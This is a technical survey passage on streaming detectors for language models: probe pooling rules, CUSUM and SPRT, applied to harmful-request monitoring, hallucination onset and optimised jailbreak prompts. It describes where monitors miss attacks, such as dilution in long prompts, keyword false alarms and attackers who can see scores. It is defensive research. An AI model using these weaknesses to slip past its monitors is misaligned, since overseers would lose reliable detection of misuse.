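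Training made as large a difference as the rule used at test time. Three probes used the same MultiMax rule at test time, but their false-alarm rates on long prompts were 44% after training with attention weights, 7.8% after training with MultiMax itself and 1.8% after training with rolling windows. The probe trained with rolling windows missed 1.7% of the long attacks, so it was about as good as the rolling rule in the table. One plausible reason is that training on windows forces every ten-token stretch of a benign prompt to score low, whereas training on a global average leaves isolated high scores uncorrected.

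Training on long prompts can also avoid dilution. An attention probe trained this way had error rates of 1.2% and 1.3%, the best balance of any probe. But the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

To check how reliable the ranking was, the researchers estimated how often each design would win if they repeated the procedure of training 100 probes and keeping the best. The rolling probe beat the mean and the moving average in every resample, and beat attention and MultiMax in more than 99%. It won 48% of the time against its own variant with MultiMax at test time, and 51% against a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search. The results therefore support some combination of local evidence and a maximum, but don't single out one formula. The researchers chose the rolling probe for further work because its results varied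 less between training runs.

The rolling probe had an error of 2.6% across all nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had an error of 2.0%, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. No rule was best on every test set. The moving average missed only 5% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, compared with 26% for the rolling probe, but it also flagged 75% of benign multi-turn conversations about security.

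### When averages win

Averages did better in an earlier comparison. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained on short synthetic texts and tested on six outside datasets. Attention, a softmax-weighted mean and the plain mean did best, with small differences between them. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means over 40-token windows came close only on a set of doctor-patient conversations.

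McKenzie and colleagues explain that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while a maximum reflects only the highest-scoring token. A single sentence asking for an exploit can be harmful regardless of context. But a worried question about a medicine may be high-stakes only because of the patient's age and symptoms, given several sentences earlier.

Length also matters, and none of their conversations exceeded about 4,000 tokens, with most far shorter. A 50-token passage accounts for a sixth of the average in a 300-token conversation, but only 1/18,000 in a 900,000-token prompt. Google's researchers found the same pattern on 12 public datasets with similar training and test texts. The attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for both MultiMax and the rolling rule.

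Even on short texts, the attention probe showed both kinds of failure. It flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it once the word "emergency" was removed. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a travel itinerary. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, yet the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. They recommend using such probes as a first filter rather than a monitor whose alarms reach users directly.

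### Averages and windows on the toy stream

In the toy stream, the mean of a benign 1,000-token episode has a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or 0.032, so a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.33 × 0.032, or about 0.074. The weak 50-token passage raises the mean by 0.05 and triggers the alarm about 23% of the time. The strong token raises the mean by 0.006 and triggers the alarm about 2% of the time, hardly more often than a benign episode does.

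A rolling mean over 16 tokens has 985 windows in the episode, and dividing the 1% budget equally among them gives a threshold of about 1.07. The exact threshold is slightly lower because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens and tend to cross together. Any one window inside the weak passage crosses 1.07 about 40% of the time. Three windows fit into the passage without overlapping, so the chance that one or more crosses is at least 1 − 0.6^3, or 78%.

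The table applies the same calculation to other window lengths. Where windows overlap, it gives bounds.

| Window length in tokens | Threshold | Catches the strong token | Catches the weak 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the maximum) | 4.26 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.35 | at most 9% | at least 52% |
| 16 | 1.07 | at most 5% | at least 78% |
| 50 | 0.60 | at most 2% | over 99% |
| 1,000 (the mean) | 0.074 | 2% | 23% |

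Averaging over w tokens divides the spike by w but the noise only by √w, so the spike quickly becomes harder to distinguish from the noise as w grows. A longer window makes the passage stand out more until the window is as long as the passage, after which each additional token adds only noise.

Windows also work much better than the mean on long texts. In an episode of a million tokens, the threshold for 50-token windows rises only from 0.60 to 0.79, and the rule still detects the weak passage at least 92% of the time. The whole-episode mean detects it about 1% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. But the operator doesn't know how long the passage will be. A rule that accumulates evidence and resets, such as CUSUM in the next section, doesn't require choosing a window length in advance.

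The figures for the mean assume one check at the end of the episode. To stop a reply midway, a monitor would have to check the running mean at every token, and the threshold of 0.074 would then cause false alarms from the first token. After one token, the running mean is that token's score, which exceeds 0.074 in 47% of benign episodes. After ten tokens, the mean still has a standard deviation of 0.32 and exceeds the threshold in 41% of benign episodes. About 90% of benign episodes cross it at some point.

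A constant threshold would have to exceed 2.33 to prevent this at the first token alone, and the weak passage would then almost never trigger it. The operator can instead wait for a minimum number of tokens, or start with a high threshold and lower it in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of tokens so far. Either way, the calibration has to count an alarm at any point in a benign episode as a false alarm. A rolling window avoids the problem once it is full, because every window averages the same number of tokens. Attention-weighted averages are still affected, because the few tokens available at the start of a reply share all the weight.

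### Requiring several windows to agree

Windows still respond to clusters of alarming words, which are common in legitimate science. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that streaming probes lean on a few keywords and so raise false alarms on benign conversations about biology and chemistry. Their remedy, published in April, modifies the training of Anthropic's second-generation probe. It keeps the 16-token average z̄_t of the probe's logits but replaces the softmax-weighted loss with the mean of the K highest windows:

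z_seq = (1/K) · Σ z̄_t, summed over the K windows with the highest z̄_t.

Training with K = 8 raises the average score of the eight highest-scoring windows in harmful exchanges and keeps those scores low in harmless ones. Performance improved as K rose from 4 to 8 but fell at 16, where low-scoring windows began to dilute the high-scoring ones.

This requirement is loose because a single extreme token can fill all eight places by itself. Consecutive windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so that token raises the averages of 16 windows. If one token scores +8 and the rest score −4, the best eight windows all average −3.25. Top-K averaging can spread the training signal over more tokens, but a one-token spike can still raise the final score.

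A second change targets spikes more directly. For benign exchanges only, the training loss penalizes the variance of the window scores, with more weight on higher-scoring windows. Suppose four windows average −4 and a fifth averages +2. The weighted variance is about 8.6, which adds 0.086 to the loss at the setting He and colleagues used. If all five windows average −4, the penalty is zero. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges too made detection slightly worse, presumably because real harm is often confined to a few places. When the trained probe runs on live text, an exponential moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.1 smooths its scores further.

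On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues report that the new training improved detection at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over the earlier Anthropic method. This figure is probably in percentage points, because the reported 16.80% gain in log-scale AUROC is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%. Top-K windows alone accounted for 13.5 points of the 16.8-point log-scale gain, and the variance penalty added the rest. On chemistry, the combined gain was only 1.7 to 2.8 points across three models.

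The same tests included Google's rolling attention probe, retrained on the new data. When the benign examples were ordinary chats, it scored 93.4% on the log scale on Llama-3.1-8B, close to the top-K probe's 96.0%. On biological conversations that included both permitted and forbidden requests, it scored only 19.6%, compared with 68.3% for the top-K probe. A few technical terms may be enough to fill its ten-token window. Google's long benign prompts were mostly ordinary code, so they would have exposed this weakness less.

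Dangerous-sounding keywords still cause errors. When He and colleagues wrote 448 innocent prompts around such terms, including crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, every probe did worse on them than on the main tests. Requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, also set off most of the probes. Long expert conversations are especially hard because many windows can score high without any harmful intent. On the six datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, where exchanges averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, the top-K probe gained at most 1.1 points over Anthropic's earlier method and scored slightly below the best simple average.

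### Learning features before taking the maximum

Results on averages and maxima differ partly because the rules are combining different things. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (May 2026) compared the two on hallucination detection, using three language models and four question-answering datasets. When they trained a classifier on the mean or maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations across tokens, the maximum did worse in nine of the 12 model-dataset pairs. When they instead trained a layer to extract features from each token before combining the tokens, the maximum did better in all 12.

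Their detector computes 256 features per token, each of which is zero unless the token activates it. For every feature k it keeps the highest value in the answer, and then takes a weighted sum:

score = Σ_k c_k · max_j max(0, W_k·x_j).

This is close to MultiMax with 256 heads and a learned weight c_k for each. AlphaEvolve's search started from an attention probe and produced a similar design early on.

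Computing learned features before taking the maximum matters because a single coordinate of a raw activation vector usually has no clear meaning. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate combines values from different tokens, and the classifier can no longer recover which values occurred together. A learned feature can respond to a meaningful combination of values within one token, so its maximum retains useful information. On one model and dataset, learning features first raised AUROC from 0.880 to 0.937 with the maximum, while AUROC with the mean went from 0.913 to 0.911. The mean hardly changes because averaging preserves linear combinations of coordinates.

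Fujikawa and Sato also analyse why the maximum helps during training. If a feature is active on only a fraction α of the tokens, averaging shrinks the training signal that reaches it. Under a simplifying assumption about the sizes of the activation vectors, the squared gradient is at least 1/α² times as large under the maximum as under averaging. For a feature active on 5% of tokens, it is at least 400 times as large. The result compares the two rules at the same parameter values, so it doesn't prove that a probe fully trained with the maximum will be more accurate.

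A token score must also suit the rule used to combine scores across tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes to the last token of each text, then applied them to every token and kept the maximum score. The maximum gave a lower AUROC than the last token's score in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for a truthfulness probe. A probe trained only on final tokens can give arbitrary scores on other tokens, and the maximum selects the highest of them.

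The question-answering responses in Fujikawa and Sato's main test averaged only 6 to 35 tokens. On answers with a median of about 740 tokens, the maximum scored 0.783 and the mean 0.759 on one model, and both scored 0.739 on another. These scores measure how well the detector ranks finished answers, so they don't show which rule would raise fewer false alarms in a live stream.

Running the detector live would take little compute, since it only updates 256 maxima, and it added a median of 0.5% to response time. But some of the learned weights c_k can be negative, so a new maximum can lower the total score. The score could then cross the threshold mid-answer and fall back below it by the end. An operator who wants to stop answers early would have to calibrate the threshold on the highest score reached during each benign answer, because calibrating on final scores would understate the false-alarm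 rate.

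## Detecting where a hallucination starts: the CUSUM rule

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up evidence without a fixed window. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control, where engineers relied on control charts that compared only the latest measurement with a limit. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that such charts are simple but can be slow to reveal small changes. The highest-score rule has the same weakness, which CUSUM addresses by combining small pieces of evidence over time.

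### How CUSUM works

CUSUM first converts each token score s_t into a log-likelihood ratio,

z_t = ln( f_1(s_t) / f_0(s_t) ),

where f_1 is the distribution of scores on bad tokens and f_0 the distribution on benign ones. If z_t = 1, the score is about 2.7 times as probable on a bad token as on a benign one. The rule then keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero,

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + z_t), starting from W_0 = 0,

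and raises an alarm at the first token where W_t reaches a threshold h.

On average z_t is negative for benign tokens and positive for bad ones, so the sum stays near zero until the onset and then climbs. For the weak passage in the toy stream, which raises the mean score from 0 to 1, z_t = s_t − 0.5. Here is how five tokens might look:

| Token | Score | Log-likelihood ratio | Sum without resets | CUSUM |
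|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The reset matters more as the benign stretch gets longer. After 500 benign tokens, a sum without resets would be about −250, and it would take 500 bad tokens to bring it back to zero. Tests that never reset, covered in the next section, suit episodes that are bad from the start.

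At token 5, the CUSUM equals the sum of the ratios from token 3 onwards, which is the largest sum from any starting token. In general, the CUSUM at each token equals the largest such sum over all possible onsets so far, although the rule stores only one number. The onset that gives the largest sum is the one that best fits the scores. This is the token after the last reset, here token 3, so that token serves as an estimate of the onset.

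### Choosing the threshold

*Beyond boundaries* describes Lorden's argument linking the threshold h to false alarms. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a separate test at every token, with each test adding up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting point without resetting, and raising an alarm as soon as any test reaches h. On benign text, the likelihood ratio in each test averages 1 at every step, so the chance that it ever reaches e^h is at most e^(−h). Lorden showed that the average run length (ARL) of CUSUM is therefore at least e^h.

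The same argument gives a limit for whole episodes. An episode of n tokens contains n starting points, so the chance of a false alarm is at most n · e^(−h). To keep it below α, the operator can set

h = ln(n/α).

After the onset, each bad token adds an average of D, the mean of z_t on bad tokens, to the sum. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats (units of evidence on the natural-log scale). The delay is therefore about h/D tokens.

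For the toy stream, with 1,000 tokens and a 1% budget, h = ln(100,000), or about 11.5. Each token in the weak passage adds 0.5 nats on average, so the alarm comes after about 23 tokens. The sum over all 50 tokens averages 25 nats, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so it exceeds 11.5 in 97% of cases. CUSUM detects the passage at least that often, because it can also cross the threshold before the passage ends.

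The CUSUM rule usually misses the single strong token. The token's score of about 6 adds only 5.5 to the sum, less than half of what an alarm requires. Benign tokens before or after it would have to add the other 6, which happens only about 1% of the time.

The threshold h is somewhat higher than necessary, because sums from neighbouring starting points share most of their tokens and tend to cross it together. A closer calculation for normal scores gives an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.16%. Lowering h to about 9.7 would raise that rate to the allowed 1% and shorten the delay to about 20 tokens.

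The threshold grows slowly with episode length. For a million tokens it is ln(100,000,000), or 18.4, which lengthens the delay to about 37 tokens. CUSUM would still detect the weak passage at least 82% of the time.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

CUSUM has no window length to choose, but it does require a model of how bad tokens score. The toy calculation assumed that they raise the mean score by 1. If they raise it by only 0.5, z_t averages zero and the CUSUM no longer climbs steadily. If they raise it by 2, the CUSUM climbs by 1.5 per token and crosses the threshold after about eight tokens.

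Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of CUSUM that estimates both where the shift starts and how large it is. At each token, it finds the starting point and size that best fit the scores so far. Lorden proved that, for a common family of distributions, this version is asymptotically as fast as a CUSUM that is given the size of the shift in advance. But it can't be computed by updating a single number, so the monitor has to store past scores or limit the search to a recent window.

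On the toy stream, such a search covers about 500,000 stretches of text. A stretch triggers an alarm if its total score, divided by the square root of its length, exceeds 5.49. Running the highest-score rule and CUSUM side by side, each with half of the false-alarm budget, takes less computation.

| Rule, at a 1% episode false-alarm rate or less | Catches the strong token | Catches the weak 50-token passage |
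|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 96% | 3% |
| Rolling mean over 50 tokens | at most 2% | over 99% |
| CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 | about 1% | at least 97% |
| Search over starting points and shift sizes | at least 69% | at least 94% |
| Highest score and CUSUM together | 94% | at least 96% |

The pair does almost as well on each failure as the rule best suited to that failure, and it stores only two numbers. Halving a budget does little harm here because the thresholds vary with its logarithm or even more slowly. The 50-token window beats CUSUM on the weak passage only because 50 tokens happens to be exactly the right length.

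### What the optimality theorems guarantee

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, compared rules whose ARL is at least γ by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay for the worst onset and the worst possible scores before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a sum of zero when the failure begins, since the sum can't be lower. An analyst can therefore measure the worst-case delay by simulating episodes that are bad from the first token.

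Lorden showed that no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

ln(γ) / D

when γ is large. The formula has a simple reading: limiting false alarms to one in γ tokens requires about ln(γ) nats of evidence, and each bad token supplies D. CUSUM reaches this limit as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, and not only in the limit.

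The exact result assumes that scores are independent, that their distributions before and after the onset are known, and that the change is permanent. Token scores from real detectors usually violate all three assumptions. The theorem also constrains the ARL and does not directly limit the share of benign episodes with an alarm.

Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion, which averages over the scores before the onset and takes the worst case only over the failure's start time. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) relates the two criteria through how the onset comes about. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, Lorden's criterion corresponds to an adversary who watches the observations and chooses the worst moment for the change, while Pollak's corresponds to one who knows how well the rule performs but can't see the observations. Pollak's criterion seems closer to ordinary hallucinations,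 which don't respond to the monitor, while Lorden's suits an attacker who can see the scores.

Pollak's criterion favours a related statistic, named after Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts. CUSUM keeps only the best possible onset, whereas the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) · e^(z_t), starting from R_0 = 0.

For the five tokens in the first table, R_5 is about 28. The best single onset, token 3, contributes e^2.6, or about 13.5, and the other four onsets contribute the rest. Summing over onsets helps when several neighbouring ones fit the scores almost equally well.

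On benign text, the average of R_t is t, so the chance of reaching a threshold A within n tokens is at most n/A. Setting A to 100,000 keeps this chance at or below 1% over 1,000 tokens. This is the same threshold as for CUSUM before taking logarithms. A sum of positive terms is never smaller than its largest term, so the Shiryaev–Roberts rule at this threshold never raises its alarm later than CUSUM. The gain is usually modest, and for large γ both rules have the same delay to a first approximation.

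Pollak's problem had no general exact solution for decades. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) solved it in September for any finite false-alarm level, again for independent observations with known distributions. The near-optimal rules resemble Shiryaev–Roberts, but their alarm threshold and the weight they give each possible onset can change over time. In one example with two-valued observations, Tajer proves that the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold, even one with a specially chosen starting value.

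### Five detectors on RAGTruth

Itkin tested how much of this theory carries over to text, using RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 answers, and 943 of them contain at least one hallucination. The onset is the first marked token in an answer.

Every detector receives the same 33 measurements per token. They include statistics of the text, the probabilities that the generating model gave its own words, and the output of a model that judges whether one statement supports another. The five detectors turn these measurements into alarms in different ways:

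| Detector | Average delay when it catches the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with simple normal distributions | about 41 tokens | not reported |
| Logistic regression, alarm at a high token score | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, alarm at a high token score | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, alarm at a high token score | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

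The thresholds give every detector an average run length (ARL) of 100. According to Itkin's abstract, every detector caught less than a third of hallucination onsets, but the boosted trees caught 40%.

The first detector applies Page's rule directly. It fits a normal distribution to each of the 33 measurements, treats them as independent, and adds up the log-likelihood ratios. This model fits the data poorly, so the sum accumulates errors along with evidence. Even a plain threshold on a logistic regression detected hallucinations faster.

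The last detector is what Itkin calls a learned CUSUM. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order, updates an internal state and estimates the probability that the current token is hallucinated. Training such a classifier on labelled tokens is an indirect way to learn the likelihood ratio, because the odds it estimates equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The detector subtracts a constant k from the log-odds and feeds the result into the CUSUM formula:

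W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log-odds_t − k).

The constant is halfway between the average log-odds on faithful tokens and the average on hallucinated tokens, so the sum tends to fall during faithful text and rise during hallucinated text.

### Where the speed comes from

The learned CUSUM took 19.3 fewer tokens than logistic regression, which might look like a triumph of accumulation. Itkin separated the causes by changing one component at a time:

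| Change | Delay before and after | Tokens saved (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace logistic regression with boosted trees | 30.8 → 17.9 | 12.9 (8.8 to 17.0) |
| Add CUSUM to the boosted trees | 17.9 → 13.4 | 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1) |
| Replace the trees with a recurrent network | 13.4 → 11.5 | 1.9 (−1.0 to 4.7) |

Two-thirds of the gain came from a better score for each token, and about a quarter from accumulating the scores. CUSUM also saved about 4.5 tokens when Itkin added it to logistic regression. When everything was retrained with five random seeds, accumulation saved an average of 3.4 tokens, while the recurrent network's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

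These delays cover only the onsets that each detector caught, and the detectors caught different ones. The learned CUSUM was faster than the boosted trees alone, perhaps partly because it caught easier cases, but it caught 24% of onsets instead of 40%. Itkin therefore also computed an average over all hallucinated answers, counting each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left after the onset. By that measure the delay was 56 to 66 tokens, about half the length of a typical answer.

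### How far the detectors are from the limit

To apply Lorden's formula, Itkin estimated that the 33 measurements supply about 3.5 nats of evidence per hallucinated token. At an ARL of 100, the formula then gives a minimum delay of ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A second estimation method gave 2.8 nats and a minimum of 1.6 tokens.

The figure is only a rough guide. The formula applies as the ARL becomes very large, and 100 is small. It also gives a minimum for the worst-case delay over all onsets, so a detector that catches only the most obvious onsets could have a shorter average delay. Still, the learned CUSUM's delay of 11.5 tokens is about nine times the estimated minimum, and Itkin attributes much of the gap to the token score.

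When a score isn't a true log-likelihood ratio, two numbers determine how quickly CUSUM can work. One is δ, the average amount by which a hallucinated token raises the sum. The other, ω, describes how fast false alarms become rarer as the threshold rises: the ARL grows roughly as e^(ωh). A delay of h/δ then becomes

ln(ARL) / (ω · δ).

The product ω · δ is the rate at which the score provides usable evidence. Itkin proves that it can't exceed D, and that it equals D only when the score matches the log-likelihood ratio up to scaling and a constant. For the recurrent network, ω was 0.95 and δ was 0.82, so the score provided 0.78 nats per token, which implies a delay of 5.9 tokens. The measurements contain an estimated 3.5 nats per token, about 4.5 times as much.

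If the scores are roughly normal, the rate is about 2m²/σ², where m is half the distance between the average faithful and hallucinated scores and σ is the spread of the faithful ones. Doubling every score doubles both m and σ, so rescaling a detector's confidence can't make it faster. Reshaping the scores to fit the labels better raised the rate by only 12%. Itkin also regenerated each answer five times and measured how often the new versions contradicted the original. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of evidence to the measurements, but a network retrained on the expanded measurements detected hallucinations no faster.

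Part of the explanation is that faithful and hallucinated tokens differ more in the spread of their measurements than in their averages. Differences in the averages account for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. CUSUM on a single score detects shifts in that score's average, so it misses differences in spread unless the detector converts them into such a shift. A CUSUM that tested for changes in the variances and correlations of the measurements caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, so the shortfall isn't entirely inherent in the measurements. However, this version worked only for open-weight models.

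### An operating point with too many false alarms

As the first section showed, an ARL of 100 means a false alarm on about 70% of clean 120-token answers. The share could be lower if alarms cluster, but it would probably still be far too high for a monitor that interrupts users.

The results suggest that early false alarms were common. When Itkin tightened the learned CUSUM's threshold to raise the ARL from 50 to 100 and then 200, the share of onsets caught rose from 19% to 24% and then 32%. A stricter threshold can't make a monitor more sensitive, so the share probably rose because an alarm before the onset counts as a miss, and a stricter threshold prevents some of those alarms.

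The detectors can be compared with a monitor that raises alarms at random. Suppose it has a 1% chance of an alarm at each token, which gives the same ARL of 100, and a hallucination starts 50 tokens into a 120-token answer. The monitor has a 61% chance of reaching the onset without a false alarm, and then a 51% chance of raising an alarm in the remaining 70 tokens. It would therefore catch about 31% of onsets by chance, with an average delay of about 30 tokens. Logistic regression caught 31% with a delay of 30.8 tokens. The match is this close partly by luck, since real onsets vary in position, but at this ARL a 31% catch rate is weak evidence that a detector works. The shorter delays of the other detectors are better evidence that their alarms respond to the hallucination.

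Hallucinations may also end before the alarm comes. In RAGTruth, a hallucinated token is followed by another about 90.7% of the time, so hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens. Only about a third would last longer than the learned CUSUM's average delay. An alarm after the passage can still warn the reader, but the theory assumes a permanent change, and here the evidence stops growing once the model returns to faithful text.

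A 1% false-alarm rate per answer requires an ARL of 12,000. The formula suggests that the delay would then double to about 23 tokens, since ln(12,000) is roughly twice ln(100). Only about one passage in ten lasts that long. Catching hallucinations of ordinary length with so few false alarms would require much more evidence per token.

### Correlated scores and the textbook formulas

The bound e^(−h) assumes that each token's log-likelihood ratio is new evidence. If neighbouring scores largely repeat one another, CUSUM counts the same evidence several times. If a detector in the toy stream produced every score twice in a row, a threshold of 11.5 would require only 5.75 nats of real evidence, and the false-alarm rate for 1,000 tokens would rise from about 0.16% to about 22%.

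Itkin's recurrent network shows a similar effect, since about 22 of its neighbouring scores carry as much information as one independent score. When Itkin measured how the ARL grew with the threshold, ω was about 0.044 instead of the expected 0.95, again a factor of about 22. Raising the threshold by 1 should have made false alarms about 2.6 times rarer, but it made them only about 4% rarer.

With the measured value of ω, the delay formula predicts about 126 tokens, which is longer than a typical answer and about 11 times the observed delay of 11.5. According to Itkin, the formula fails because it describes sums over many correlation times, whereas the detector catches onsets within a single one. The version that ignores correlation predicts 5.9 tokens, which is too short, so neither version can replace measurements on real answers.

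In principle, CUSUM can handle dependent scores. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version by Tze Leung Lai in which each ratio compares how probable the new score is in hallucinated text with how probable it is in faithful text, given all the earlier scores. A score that repeats its neighbour then adds almost nothing, and the ARL is again at least e^h. But this requires an accurate model of how scores depend on one another in both kinds of text. Calibrating the threshold on complete benign answers is much easier. The section on repetition loops covers another approach, a CUSUM built from bets.

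### CUSUM on token entropy

Accumulation helped more in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026), a study of jailbreak prompts that end in machine-optimised text meant to bypass a model's safety training. Some of this text reads fluently, so a filter for improbable wording can miss it. Their detector also works token by token, but on the user's prompt instead of the model's output.

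The detector accumulates entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. For each deployment, it computes the median entropy over the fixed system prompt and a robust measure of its spread. At each user token, it subtracts that median from the token's entropy, divides by the spread, and feeds the result into CUSUM. A few unusually uncertain tokens have little effect, but a sustained rise in entropy pushes the sum over the threshold. The method needs no training and uses probabilities the model already computes.

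They compared it with windowed perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the model, averages this over short windows, and keeps the highest average. For each of six open-weight models, they tested both detectors on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, chosen so that perplexity over the whole prompt was almost useless for telling the two apart. Both detectors used thresholds that maximised F1 on separate training data.

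| Model | F1, best windowed perplexity | F1, entropy CUSUM | AUROC, best windowed perplexity | AUROC, entropy CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

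CUSUM also located the attacks more accurately. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where every alarm fell inside the optimised text. For windowed perplexity, the share was 17% to 46%, depending on the window length, partly because many windows straddled the edge of that text.

Much of the improvement came from accumulation itself. With the same entropies, CUSUM had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for an alarm based on the highest single value. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues used each token's surprise instead of entropy, CUSUM reached 0.87 and the best window only 0.74. They kept entropy for their main detector because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. Accumulation helped more here than on RAGTruth, plausibly because the optimised text continues to the end of the prompt, while a typical hallucination ends after about 11 tokens.

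The remaining 20.4% of prompts that triggered the detector on LLaMA-2-7B were benign. Together with the F1 score, this implies false alarms on roughly one in five benign prompts. The benign prompts were deliberately difficult, but the detector still seems better suited to being a first filter than to blocking users. The researchers tested it as a filter that decided which prompts to send to the safety classifier LLaMA Guard, using a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, about 4% of them attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, the filter reduced calls to the classifier by 17% to 22%.

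The threshold may also need adjusting for prompt length. Page's log-likelihood ratios have a negative average on benign data, so the sum keeps drifting back to zero. The entropy detector subtracts only the baseline, so its increments on benign text average about zero if the baseline fits. For independent increments with a standard deviation of 1, the highest value of the sum would average about 12.5 over 100 tokens and 40 over 1,000. Subtracting a small constant at every token would restore the downward drift, but the detector would then miss weaker shifts.

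Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead found that adding 0.5 at every token improved F1 on all six models. With that setting, the sum tends to rise even on benign text, so it partly measures prompt length. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a difference in length between attacks and benign prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues present the method as a heuristic and don't claim it is optimal, because entropy isn't a log-likelihood ratio and neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent.

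## E-valuator: likelihood-ratio tests for agent trajectories

Some episodes are bad from the start, for example when an agent misreads its task. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is the classical test for this case. It works like CUSUM without the resets. E-valuator, a 2025 method for detecting agents that are heading toward a wrong answer, builds on the SPRT.

### Wald's two boundaries

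Abraham Wald developed the SPRT during the Second World War for testing military equipment, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, and published it as Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After t scores, the likelihood ratio is

Λ_t = [f_1(s_1) · ... · f_1(s_t)] / [f_0(s_1) · ... · f_0(s_t)],

where f_1 and f_0 are again the distributions of bad and benign scores. The test raises an alarm if Λ_t reaches an upper boundary B, declares the episode benign if Λ_t falls to a lower boundary A, and otherwise takes another observation.

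The boundaries follow from two error rates: α, the share of benign episodes with a false alarm, and β, the share of bad episodes that the test declares benign. Consider every sequence of scores that ends at the upper boundary. Each is at least B times as probable in a bad episode as in a benign one. Together these sequences have probability 1 − β in bad episodes and α in benign ones, so 1 − β is at least B · α. The same reasoning at the lower boundary shows that β is at most A · (1 − α). Treating both limits as equalities gives Wald's approximate boundaries:

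B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

For α = 1% and β = 5%, B is 95 and A is about 0.051. On the log scale, the running sum must rise to 4.55 for an alarm or fall to −2.99 for a benign verdict.

These values are approximate because the last observation usually carries the ratio past the boundary, an effect called overshoot. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that one of the two error rates can then exceed its target, although their sum can't exceed α + β. The excess is small here because the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.01/0.95, or about 1.05%. Setting B = 1/α and A = β keeps both rates within their targets but takes slightly more observations.

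Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average, whether the episode is benign or bad. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, calls the result unexpectedly strong because no such test can reach faster verdicts on bad episodes, even by accepting slower ones on benign episodes.

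Suppose the tokens in a toy episode are either all bad, with a mean score of 1, or all benign, with a mean score of 0. A fixed-length test needs 16 tokens to achieve error rates of 1% and 5%. The SPRT needs about ten on average if the episode is bad and about seven if it is benign.

The theorem assumes that observations are independent, that the analyst knows both distributions exactly, and that the entire stream comes from one of them. Real token scores rarely meet the first two conditions, and an episode that turns bad partway through violates the third.

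### Why a monitor drops the lower boundary

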